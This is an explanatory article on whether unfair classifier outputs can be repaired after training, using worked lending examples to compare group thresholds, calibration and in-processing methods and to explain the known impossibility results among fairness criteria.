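# Whether unfair model outputs can be repaired after training by ensembling or calibration

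## What is a fairness violation, and when can it be corrected?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how the decisions and errors of predictive models differ across social groups. Banks, hospitals, courts and colleges use these models to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment, bail or a call from an adviser. A model can be highly accurate on average and still systematically disadvantage one group, as Ferrara (2026) notes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. The people responsible can then change the data or the training, or they can keep the model and change only its outputs. Changing the outputs is cheap and quick, and an organisation that bought its model from a vendor often has no other choice. Researchers disagree about how much it can achieve.

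### A lender with two groups

Suppose a lender scores 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. If everyone received a loan, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B would repay. The share of each group that would repay is its base rate, which is 50% for group A and 20% for group B. The lender cannot know in advance who would repay, so its model gives each applicant a risk score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of an outcome, here repayment. For simplicity, the model in this example gives only three different scores.

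| Risk score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 40 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 160 | 240 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 720 | 72 |

A lender turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and approving everyone who scores above it. With a threshold of 0.5, only the applicants who scored 0.8 get loans. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that 0.5 gives the fewest errors if the scores are accurate and a wrong approval costs as much as a wrong refusal. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would set a higher threshold. A confusion table sorts the approvals and refusals by whether each applicant would have repaid.

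| Decision and outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays (true positive) | 320 | 32 |
| Approved, defaults (false positive) | 80 | 8 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false negative) | 180 | 168 |
| Refused, would have defaulted (true negative) | 420 | 792 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of actual positives that the model classes as positive. It is 64% in group A (320 of 500) and 16% in group B (32 of 200). The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model classes as positive, which is 16% in group A and 1% in group B. Overall accuracy, however, is higher in group B, at 82% against 74% in group A, because most of group B would default and the lender refuses nearly everyone in the group. Those refused include 168 of the 200 people in group B who would have repaid.

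The meaning of "positive" depends on the application. For the lender, it is the favourable result. In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), McConvey, Zhai and colleagues studied a college's early-warning system in which "positive" meant that a student would probably succeed, so a false positive was a struggling student whom no adviser contacted. If developers predict default rather than repayment, false positives become false negatives and vice versa.

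### Four criteria

Write D = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for repayment, R for the risk score and G for the group.

Demographic parity means equal rates of positive decisions across groups: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). The lender approves 40% of group A and 4% of group B, so it violates demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made two objections to this criterion. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. The criterion also rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. A lender that foresaw every outcome would approve 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, violating the criterion.

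Their alternative, equal opportunity, considers only people who would repay. It requires equal true positive rates, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B), so that a good payer has the same chance of a loan in either group. The lender violates this condition because the chances are 64% in group A and 16% in group B. Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who would default, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B). The lender violates that too, with rates of 16% in group A and 1% in group B. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria.

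Calibration within groups applies to the scores, not the decisions. Of the people in a group who receive score r, a share r should turn out positive: P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r for every score and each group. The lender's scores meet this condition. Among applicants who scored 0.4, for instance, 160 of 400 repay in group A and 96 of 240 in group B, which is 40% in both groups. If group B's repayment rate at that score had been 30%, the lender could have recalibrated by changing those applicants' scores to 0.3. Calibration describes the people who share a score collectively, and *Classification* warns against reading the score as a fact about one person.

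So the same model meets one criterion and fails three. Such conflicts are not specific to the invented numbers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that when base rates differ, calibrated scores and equal error rates conflict except in special cases. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues found in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that calibration is compatible with at most one equal-error condition.

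A fairness violation is then the gap that remains under the chosen criterion, and its size depends on how the gap is measured. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) measures a violation of equalized odds by the larger of the two gaps, which for the lender is 48 percentage points. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) averages the two, which gives 31.5 points for the same decisions. Others use ratios, as in the "80 percent rule" from American discussions of discrimination law, under which the lower approval rate should be at least four fifths of the higher. The lender's ratio is one tenth. Ferrara found that standard metrics often flag violations in small groups that are little more than noise, while fixed cut-offs miss real disparities in large groups, and therefore proposes statistical tests instead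 of single figures.

### Where a correction can act

The three criteria that the lender fails depend only on decisions, outcomes and group membership. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious", because checking them doesn't require knowing how the model works. For the same reason, anyone who can change the decisions can change the size of the violation.

Suppose the lender keeps its threshold of 0.5 for group A and lowers it to 0.3 for group B. It now also approves the 240 people in group B who scored 0.4, of whom 96 repay. Group B's true positive rate rises to 128 of 200, or 64%, matching group A's, so equal opportunity holds. Equalized odds still narrowly fails, because the false positive rate is 19% for group B and 16% for group A. Approval rates also differ, at 40% for group A and 28% for group B. The lender needed past outcomes sorted by group to find the new threshold, and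 must know each applicant's group to apply it, but it did not need the model's training data or internal workings.

Changing a threshold in this way is post-processing, a correction to a trained model's outputs. Pre-processing corrects the training data. For example, the lender might give the records of group B's good payers more weight before training, an approach that *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces to work by Kamiran and Calders in 2012. In-processing changes the training procedure, for instance by adding a penalty for gaps between groups to the quantity that training minimises, as *OxonFair* (2024) describes. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) found that in-processing was the most common approach, used in 212 of 341 publications, compared with 123 for pre-processing and 56 for post-processing. Some publications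 used more than one.

According to *Classification*, building the fairness criterion into training can give the most useful classifier, because the optimisation accounts for it from the start, but this requires the raw data and control of the training pipeline. Post-processing works on any model that returns a score, which matters when a vendor retrains on its own schedule or a company sells access to a model without releasing it. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) points out that developers of closed language models expose only the output text and, at best, its probabilities. A common objection to post-processing is that it openly treats groups differently. After the lender's correction, an applicant with a score of 0.4 gets a loan in group B but not in group A.

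Ensembles fit this scheme awkwardly. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models by averaging or voting. In the deep ensembles that Schweighofer and colleagues studied, the members are neural networks with the same design, trained separately on the same data from different random starting points. If three such models score an applicant 0.4, 0.6 and 0.65, the ensemble's score is 0.55 and the application passes a threshold of 0.5, although the first model alone would have rejected it. Averaging resembles post-processing because it happens after training and doesn't change the members. But someone must first train the extra models, which a customer with access only to a single vendor's score cannot do.

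### Two questions and two claims

Discussions of repair often conflate two questions: whether unfairness can be removed from a trained model's outputs, and whether accuracy lost to a fairness constraint can be regained while the constraint still holds.

The two questions have different answers for the lender's correction. It closed a 48-point gap in the true positive rate without changing the model. But of the 240 people newly approved, 144 default and 96 repay, so the lender makes 48 more wrong decisions than before, and overall accuracy falls from 78.2% to 75.8%. Moving group B's threshold back to 0.5 would restore that accuracy but also the whole violation. For the answer to the second question to be yes, the lender would have to eliminate some of those 48 extra errors while keeping the true positive rates equal, for example by using an ensemble whose scores better distinguish people who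 repay from people who default.

The first question is trivial if accuracy does not matter, because refusing all 2,000 applicants satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds at once, though it helps nobody. Researchers therefore compare methods by the fairness–accuracy frontier, which is the highest accuracy attainable at each permitted size of violation. *An Empirical Study of Modular Bias Mitigators and Ensembles* (2022) treats the two questions separately, testing first whether ensembles improve fairness and then whether they improve predictive performance once a bias correction is in place.

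One side of the wider dispute claims that adjusting outputs is enough. Hardt and colleagues supported this claim with a proof about the ideal score, which is the true probability of repayment given everything on record about the applicant. They showed that the best decisions satisfying equalized odds, or equal opportunity, can be derived from that score and group membership alone, so no change to the training could improve on them. For imperfect scores, they bounded the extra loss by how far the score departs from the ideal one. Cruz and Hardt tested the claim by training 11,000 models, many with pre- or in-processing methods, mostly on data from a large American census survey. Setting group thresholds on the single most accurate model matched or beat the accuracy of every other method at the same level of disparity. They limit this result to tabular data, not images or text, and to cases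 where the aim is to equalize error rates, a choice they do not defend.

The opposing claim is that only upstream changes work, meaning changes to the choice of target, the labels, the data or the training. Chen, Johansson and Sontag made an early case for it in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), with data collection as the remedy. They split the difference in error between two groups into three parts:

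gap = | (N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) |

N is noise, the error that no model could avoid given the recorded variables. B is bias in the statistical sense, the error that arises because the chosen type of model fits the group poorly. V is variance, the error that comes from chance variation in the training sample, and it tends to be larger for a group with few records. Chen and colleagues showed that if noise differs between the groups, no model can close the gap without new variables or more bias or variance than the best possible classifier would have. In practice, accepting more bias or variance can mean making predictions worse for the better-served group. They consider corrections that randomize predictions ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

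McConvey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from practice. Using 168,550 student records from an Ontario college, they tested six corrections under the restrictions that a vendor's contract would impose. None brought consistent gains, and two favoured international students, who already had the higher rate of positive predictions, because the implementations treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. The researchers conclude that such methods "can only ever manage symptoms" while the features, training data and outcome definitions stay out of reach. The study is good evidence that output corrections can go wrong, but weaker evidence that changing the features, data or definitions would have worked, since the researchers tested no such changes. They also could not tell whether the international students' higher rates came from the algorithm, from admissions or from differences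 in support.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side holds fixed. Cruz and Hardt take the features and recorded outcomes as given and look for the best decisions those allow. Chen and colleagues ask what becomes possible with more records or better variables. Both can be right, because a threshold may be the best use of a given score even if a better score would lead to fewer errors. The strongest version of the upstream claim is false, since the lender closed its gap in true positive rates by changing one threshold. The serious dispute is over the 48 extra errors and the accuracy of the repayment records. If those records understate how many people in group B would have repaid, the actual true positive rates differ even though both are measured at 64%.

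## Do thresholds set after training cost more accuracy than fairness built in earlier?

The lender in the previous section equalized its true positive rates by lowering one threshold, which led to 48 more wrong decisions. A different training procedure might have equalized them with fewer mistakes. To find out, researchers need to know the best result that thresholds can give with a particular score, and whether any other method improves on it. Hardt and colleagues found that best result with a geometric method, which later studies use as their baseline.

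### Finding a point that every group can reach

Each threshold gives a group one false positive rate and one true positive rate, which can be plotted as a point with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. At (0, 0) the lender refuses everyone. As it lowers the threshold, it approves more good payers and more defaulters, until it approves everyone at (1, 1). The path between these corners is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If a score separates good payers from defaulters well, its curve bends towards the top left. Approving people at random gives points on the diagonal.

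The method has four steps:

1. Draw a separate ROC curve for each group, using past scores and outcomes.
2. Find the convex hull of each curve, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains it. The lender can reach any point in the hull by choosing at random between thresholds. If it tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which of two thresholds to use, its rates fall halfway between the two points.
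3. Find the region that all the hulls share. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same pair of rates, so the pair must lie in every hull.
4. Choose the point in the shared region where errors cost least, and work out which threshold or mix of thresholds takes each group there.

If a group's curve runs through the chosen point, a single threshold is enough. If the curve passes above the point, the lender has to make its decisions for that group worse by adding randomness. It approves everyone above an upper threshold, refuses everyone below a lower one, and approves people in between with a fixed probability.

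Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy than equalized odds because only the true positive rates must match. Each group can stay on its own ROC curve, and if the score is continuous, one deterministic threshold per group is enough. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), deterministic group thresholds are also optimal for demographic parity and for equal false positive rates, whereas equalized odds requires randomized thresholds.

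At any false positive rate, the shared region extends only up to the lowest of the groups' curves. Corrected decisions therefore perform no better than those for the worst-served group, and *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) points out that they often perform worse. This can happen when the curves cross, because different groups then set the limit at different false positive rates.

### A case in which one group loses and nobody gains

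Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and half of each group would repay. The lender can use its score to apply a strict or a lenient rule to each group.

| Group and rule | False positive rate | True positive rate | Defaulters approved | Good payers refused | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict | 0.1 | 0.6 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| A, lenient | 0.3 | 0.8 | 150 | 100 | 250 |
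| B, strict | 0.1 | 0.4 | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| B, lenient | 0.3 | 0.7 | 150 | 150 | 300 |

With the lenient rule in both groups, the lender makes 550 errors in 2,000 decisions, an accuracy of 72.5%. No other choice of rules would result in fewer errors. The false positive rates already match between the groups, but the true positive rates differ by 10 percentage points.

Group A's hull contains the whole of group B's, so the shared region is simply group B's hull. Its best point is (0.3, 0.7), where group B already is. Group A has to move there from (0.3, 0.8), and no threshold does that. The lender therefore follows group A's lenient rule with probability 0.8, and otherwise ignores the score and approves the applicant with probability 0.3. Group A's rates become:

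false positive rate = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.3

true positive rate = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7

Equalized odds now holds exactly. The lender approves 350 of group A's 500 good payers, down from 400, and still approves 150 of the group's defaulters. Nothing changes for group B. The correction adds 50 errors, all refusals of good payers in group A, and overall accuracy falls to 70%. Reaching equality by making one group's results worse without improving another's is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) treats such losses as avoidable harms that need a justification.

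If the lender wanted only equal opportunity, it could toss a coin to choose between group A's strict and lenient rules, which gives rates of (0.2, 0.7). Compared with the lenient rule, it would refuse 50 more good payers and 50 more defaulters, so total errors would stay at 550.

### Permitting a small gap

Exact equality is a demanding requirement, and a lender might accept a gap of up to r in each error rate. The groups then no longer have to share a point. Write x for a group's false positive rate and y for its true positive rate. In each group g, D people would default and P would repay. Approving a defaulter costs c₁ and refusing a good payer costs c₂. The lender solves this problem:

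minimise c₁ · Σ D_g x_g + c₂ · Σ P_g (1 − y_g)

subject to: (x_g, y_g) lies in the hull of group g, and for every two groups g and h, |x_g − x_h| ≤ r and |y_g − y_h| ≤ r

Cruz and Hardt observed that this is a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum within straight-line boundaries. The hulls fit this form because the hull of a curve drawn from a finite number of thresholds is a polygon. Standard software usually solves the program in seconds. In the example, with equal costs, group B stays at (0.3, 0.7) and group A's solution depends on r.

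| Permitted gap r | Group A's rates | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.30, 0.70) | 300 | 300 | 70.0% |
| 0.02 | (0.28, 0.72) | 280 | 300 | 71.0% |
| 0.05 | (0.25, 0.75) | 250 | 300 | 72.5% |

Allowing a gap of five points restores all the lost accuracy, because group A can return to the edge of its hull. Cruz and Hardt give an example in which a gap of the same size makes randomization unnecessary. So comparing two methods can be badly misleading if only one of them has to reach exact equality.

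### Eleven thousand models

According to Cruz and Hardt, many earlier comparisons were flawed in two ways. Researchers usually set thresholds for exact equality between groups, while the training method they were testing left a gap. The methods also often started from models of different quality, so a new method could win because it had better scores, even if its way of imposing fairness was no better.

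Cruz and Hardt handle the difference in quality with a method they call "unprocessing". They take a model trained for fairness and replace its decision rule with the threshold that gives the fewest errors in each group, however large the resulting gap between groups. The resulting accuracy shows how good the underlying scores are. They can then set thresholds on the same scores for any permitted gap and compare the results with the original model.

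The experiments covered four standard kinds of model: gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. Two pre-processing methods worked with all four, giving eight pairings. The in-processing methods gave another eight, because exponentiated gradient reduction worked with all four kinds, grid search with three, and FairGBM only with gradient boosting. The four models without any fairness method brought the total to 20.

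Cruz and Hardt used five census tasks, with between 0.6 million and 2.3 million records each, to predict a person's income, commuting time, health insurance coverage, change of address and employment. They ran each task once with four racial groups and once with two. They also used a medical survey of 49,075 records to predict whether someone would use health services at least ten times a year, which brought the total to 11 experiments. For each experiment, they trained 50 versions of every pairing with randomly chosen settings, which came to 1,000 models per experiment and 11,000 in all.

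In each setting they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one on validation data, regardless of fairness. They then set group thresholds on that model for a range of permitted gaps and tested the results on held-out data. Their main finding was that, within the margin of statistical error, these thresholds matched or beat the accuracy of every other model at the same gap in all 11 settings. The margin was wide for the medical survey, so the evidence there is weaker. Setting thresholds was also quick, while exponentiated gradient and grid search took ten to a hundred times as long to train as the model they started from.

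With four groups, ordinary training produced the most accurate model on only two of the five tasks, income and insurance. On the other three, Cruz and Hardt had trained the most accurate model with a fairness method. For commuting time and employment, this was a pre-processing method that removes correlations between group membership and the other features, and for change of address it was grid search. The experiments therefore support setting thresholds as the last step, whatever came before, but they don't show that developers can ignore fairness methods earlier on. On those three tasks, a conventionally trained model might not have done as well after thresholding. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may sometimes gain accuracy simply from using more computing power. With 1,000 candidates for each task, a narrow lead could also be luck.

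Unprocessing can make a fair model more accurate, but it also makes the model less fair. When Cruz and Hardt unprocessed fairness-trained models on the income task, accuracy rose, but the gaps grew to about the size found in ordinary models. In the example above, unprocessing would return group A to its lenient rule, which would remove the 50 extra errors and bring back the 10-point gap.

Ordinary models, by contrast, hardly changed when Cruz and Hardt unprocessed them. Their scores tend to be calibrated within groups, and for calibrated scores the same threshold gives the lowest expected cost in every group. If a default costs a lender c₁ and refusing a good payer costs c₂, approving someone with score s has an expected cost of (1 − s)c₁, and refusing them has an expected cost of s·c₂. These are equal when s = c₁/(c₁ + c₂), which doesn't depend on group membership. If a default costs four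 times as much as refusing a good payer, the best threshold is 0.8 for everyone. Setting different thresholds for different groups therefore raises the expected cost when scores are calibrated, unless nobody's score lies between the thresholds.

### Why good scores are enough

Hardt and colleagues' theorem about the ideal score gives a reason to expect this result. The proof starts with a fair classifier that may use every detail of an applicant's file. If we replace each file with that of a random person who has the same ideal score and group, the classifier's error rates in each group stay the same, because the ideal score already captures everything the file reveals about repayment. The new procedure is as accurate and fair as the old one but uses only the score and the group. Therefore no fair classifier, however it was trained, can be more accurate than the best fair rule based on those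 two things.

Real scores are only estimates. For these, Hardt and colleagues proved that the best equalized-odds rule based on an estimated score R̂ satisfies

expected loss ≤ (lowest expected loss of any equalized-odds rule) + 2√2 · d(R̂, R*)

where R* is the ideal score and d measures the distance between the two. To find d, take the people in one group with one actual outcome, such as good payers in group B, and compare the shares who score above some threshold under R̂ and under R*. The distance is the largest difference for any threshold, group and outcome. If it is 0.01, and the loss is the share of wrong decisions, thresholds sacrifice at most 2.8 percentage points of accuracy compared with the best possible method. The same bound holds for equal opportunity.

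Nobody can calculate d in practice, because the ideal score is unknown. Cruz and Hardt think gradient boosting comes close to the ideal score on tabular data, which would explain their findings.

### When correction after training fails

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases in which post-processing does very badly. Their main example uses only group membership and one other yes-or-no fact. For a lender, that fact could be whether the applicant has a clean rent record. Both predict repayment, but group membership predicts it slightly better. For one choice of the numbers in their example, 1,000 applicants divide as follows.

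| Group | Rent record | Applicants | Would repay | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean | 370 | 360 | 0.97 |
| A | Arrears | 130 | 90 | 0.69 |
| B | Clean | 130 | 40 | 0.31 |
| B | Arrears | 370 | 10 | 0.03 |

A lender that wants only to minimize errors approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B. It makes 100 errors by approving 50 defaulters in group A and refusing 50 good payers in group B. The true positive rate is 100% in group A and zero in group B.

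Suppose someone tries to correct these decisions without seeing the rent records. Everyone within a group has received the same decision, so the person making the correction can't tell members of a group apart. The only way to equalize the error rates is to approve the same share of each group at random, which makes 500 errors, no better than tossing a coin. A lender that had ignored group membership and approved everyone with a clean rent record would have made 200 errors. It would also have met equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups.

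This does not contradict the theorem, because the failed correction started from yes-or-no decisions rather than the ideal score. Applied to that score, thresholds of 0.8 for group A and 0.2 for group B approve exactly the people with clean rent records. The lender lost the information needed to apply them when it reduced four different scores to two decisions. A customer whose vendor supplies only approvals and refusals could face the same problem.

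However, having a score is not always enough. In the other example by Woodworth and colleagues, the developer restricts the model to a few features, a common way to keep a model simple. If the model can use only one feature, it uses group membership, so its score takes just two values, one for each group. The best post-processing can then do is give everyone the same prediction, with an average squared error of 0.25. A fair model based on the rent record would have an error of at most 0.16.

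Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers generally have to account for fairness during training. Their own procedure imposes an approximate fairness constraint during training, then uses post-processing with separate data to correct the unfairness that remains. They also show that finding the best fair classifier this way is computationally intractable in general, and propose a weaker form of equalized odds that makes training feasible.

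Such cases may be uncommon outside constructed examples. They arise only when group membership predicts the outcome better than other useful information and the model has discarded that other information. Cruz and Hardt found none among their 11,000 models, though they note that scores from small datasets may lie further from the ideal. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) also suggests that the problem is uncommon. In an illustration, eliminating error-rate gaps of 0.24 and 0.40 increased the loss by 0.10, and looser constraints increased it less.

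### When the lender does not know the group

The theorem of Hardt and colleagues also assumes that the lender knows each applicant's group when it makes the decision. Lenders often don't, so they must either guess the group from the rest of the file or build fairness into the model beforehand. The strongest evidence for in-processing comes from these cases.

Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, worked out what the best correction looks like. For demographic parity with two possible decisions, each applicant gets a personal threshold, which is the average of the group thresholds weighted by the probability that the applicant belongs to each group:

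threshold for applicant x = Σ P(group g | x) · t_g

With group thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, an applicant who has a 70% chance of belonging to group B faces a threshold of 0.36. The theory extends to equal opportunity and equalized odds, where the lender has to estimate the group and the outcome together. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) gives a similar result for people grouped by several characteristics at once, such as race and sex.

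So a threshold correction is still optimal in principle, but it now depends on a second estimate, of each person's group. Xian and Zhao calculated that if the lender permits a gap of α and the group estimates have an error of ε, the actual gap can be as large as α + ε. The possible loss of accuracy grows with ε/(α + ε), so the same error can reduce accuracy much more when the fairness requirement is strict. If ε is 0.01, the ratio is one sixth when α is 0.05 and one half when α is 0.01.

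Xian and Zhao compared three post-processing methods with two in-processing methods, none of which could use a person's group at decision time. The tests involved predicting incomes and criminal reoffending, and classifying 393,423 short biographies into 28 occupations. In-processing could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases it could not reduce the gaps between groups as far as post-processing did, especially when there were more than two possible answers. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of the optimisation. One in-processing method trains many models in turn, and the other trains two networks with conflicting objectives, which makes training unstable. A lender may therefore do better with in-processing if it can tolerate a moderate gap, and with post-processing if it needs a very small one.

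The advantage of in-processing may come partly from the information it uses and not from its timing. Țifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, left a trained model alone and added a correction to its score that depends on the applicant's whole file:

corrected score = original score + T(x)

Training the correction T requires group labels for some people, but applying it does not. Țifrea and colleagues proved that for a family of simple models, which includes linear and logistic regression, the method can give the same solution as in-processing with the same fairness penalty. In linear regression, this is because the squared error of any candidate model on the training data equals the error of the best unconstrained model plus the squared distance between their predictions. Since the best model's error is constant, minimising a candidate's error plus a fairness penalty is the same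 as minimising its distance from the best model plus that penalty, which can be done after training.

The proof does not cover neural networks. But on five datasets, Țifrea and colleagues found that corrected models and models trained with the corresponding penalty had similar trade-offs between error and fairness. The method needs both the applicants' files and their scores, and a bank that buys scores from a vendor will usually have both.

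### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has mostly strengthened the case for post-processing. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) presents a post-processing method for models that predict a quantity, such as a salary, rather than a category. The method is minimax optimal, meaning no other method can guarantee a better result in the worst case, so developers can concentrate on ordinary prediction and impose demographic parity afterwards. For problems with more than two categories, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, designed an in-processing method and a post-processing method that don't require group membership at decision time. They proved that both converge to the same fairness–accuracy frontier as the data grow. Any lasting difference between two such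 methods in practice must therefore come from limited data, restricted models or imperfect optimisation.

Experiments show that these differences can be large. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) compared methods for demographic parity on two collections of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace, and two tables of personal records, Adult and COMPAS. They scored each method by the area its results cover on a plot of accuracy against fairness, where a larger area is better. FairBayes sets group thresholds on an ordinary model. EPO and FairBiNN are in-processing methods that train a new model for each level of fairness.

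| Dataset | EPO (in-processing) | FairBiNN (in-processing) | FairBayes (thresholds) | GFB (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.820 |
| UTKFace | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| Adult | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.816 |

Thresholds on an ordinary model beat both in-processing methods on Adult, one of them on CelebA, and neither on UTKFace or COMPAS. Thresholds came out ahead of both on all four datasets under a different measure, which penalises a method for poor results at some settings. In-processing reached some better combinations of accuracy and fairness, but was less consistent. The COMPAS figures also deserve caution because they varied widely between runs, and Cruz and Hardt refused to use that dataset, a collection of criminal justice records, because other researchers had found serious faults in how it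 was gathered.

GFB, Sakata and Fukuchi's own method, combines the two approaches. During training, it transforms the features so that scores bunch near the thresholds of the fairest classifier. When the lender later permits a slightly larger gap, many decisions change at once and the classifier regains more accuracy. GFB covered a larger area than plain thresholds on all four datasets, and developers can still adjust the gap without retraining. This is direct evidence that preparing for the later correction during training can help, at least for demographic parity. The two face datasets are also a kind of data that Cruz and Hardt left out.

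Pre-processing has done less well in these comparisons. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) introduces a pre-processing method but reports that two in-processing methods tended to give better trade-offs. Its argument for pre-processing is that an organisation can correct a dataset before releasing it to users it does not control. In Cruz and Hardt's study, the two pre-processing methods had poor trade-offs on their own, although one of them supplied the winning scores on two tasks.

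*Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares fairness corrections made at different stages, using synthetic records with random noise added to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Post-processing was the most reliable stage. The equalized-odds correction and a method that changes decisions close to the threshold gave consistent improvements, but a correction that tries to preserve calibration gave erratic ones.

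### When fairness costs almost nothing

The choice of method matters less if the accuracy at stake is small. If a score s is an accurate probability and both kinds of error count equally, reversing the better decision for one person adds |2s − 1| expected errors. Approving someone with a score of 0.4 produces 0.6 expected errors and refusing them produces 0.4, a difference of 0.2. The lender in the previous section approved 240 more people with this score, which accounts for its 48 extra errors (240 × 0.2). If they had all scored 0.48, approving them would have added fewer than ten.

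Thresholds therefore reduce accuracy only slightly when closing the gap changes only decisions that were nearly a toss-up, or when the gap is small to begin with. When Cruz and Hardt reduced their census tasks to the two largest racial groups, the most accurate model had a gap below 0.1 on four of the five tasks and below 0.01 on two. On the income task, the gap was 0.16 with two groups and 0.38 with four, so tests with two groups can make fairness look easier to achieve than it is.

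Rodolfa and colleagues had already questioned whether fairness must reduce accuracy, in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020). They reported negligible losses of accuracy in the policy problems they studied, and added that fairness also depends on how officials act on the predictions. Their result is a counterexample to the view that fairness always reduces accuracy substantially, but it may not hold in other applications, where the scores and the initial gaps may be quite different.

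Individuals can also lose out even when overall accuracy barely falls. In the example with strict and lenient rules, the lender satisfied equal opportunity by refusing 50 more good payers in group A. The total number of errors didn't rise because the lender also refused 50 more defaulters.

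## What can calibration repair?

Recalibration, unlike a new threshold, changes the scores themselves. In the original lender example, both groups' scores were already calibrated, so recalibration had nothing to correct, yet the true positive rates still differed by 48 percentage points. This gap arises partly because the groups have different base rates.

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

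Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that ties it to the base rate and the error rates. If p is a group's base rate, the approved good payers make up p × TPR of the group and the approved defaulters make up (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Precision is therefore

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

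which is the form that Jiang and Dobriban (2025) use in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*. Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

Suppose a lender manages a true positive rate of 0.7 and a precision of 0.6 in both groups, with 1,000 applicants in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
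| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Approved and repay | 350 | 140 |
| Approved and default | 233 | 93 |
| Would default | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 11.7% |

Once the lender has fixed the other rates, it cannot choose the values in the last row. A defaulter in group A is then four times as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in group B. If the lender set the false positive rate to 46.7% in both groups and kept the true positive rate at 70%, precision in group B would drop to 27%. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the lender approves no defaulters.

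The threshold correction in the lender example involved the same trade-off. Before the correction, 80% of approved applicants in each group repaid. Afterwards, the true positive rates matched, but 80% of approved applicants repaid in group A and 46% in group B.

Calibration does not guarantee equal precision, though the two are easy to confuse. That correction left the scores unchanged, so they stayed calibrated while precision diverged. Precision can also differ between groups under a single threshold. If the lender approved everyone with a score above 0.3, it would approve 800 people in group A, of whom 60% repay, and 280 in group B, of whom 46% repay. Calibration concerns the repayment rate at each score, but precision is an average over everyone above the threshold, and a larger share of group A's approved applicants score 0.8.

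### The same conflict without a threshold

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that scores can satisfy three fairness conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for good payers in both groups, and the same average score for defaulters in both groups.

A short calculation shows why. Calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of people who repay. If good payers average y and defaulters average x, then

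p · y + (1 − p) · x = p, so 1 − y = x · (1 − p)/p

Two groups with the same x and y but different base rates would need different values on the right-hand side, unless x is zero, in which case y is 1 and the model predicts every outcome correctly.

In the lender example, good payers have an average score of 0.644 in group A and 0.356 in group B, while defaulters average 0.356 in group A and 0.161 in group B. So good payers in group B score the same on average as defaulters in group A, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

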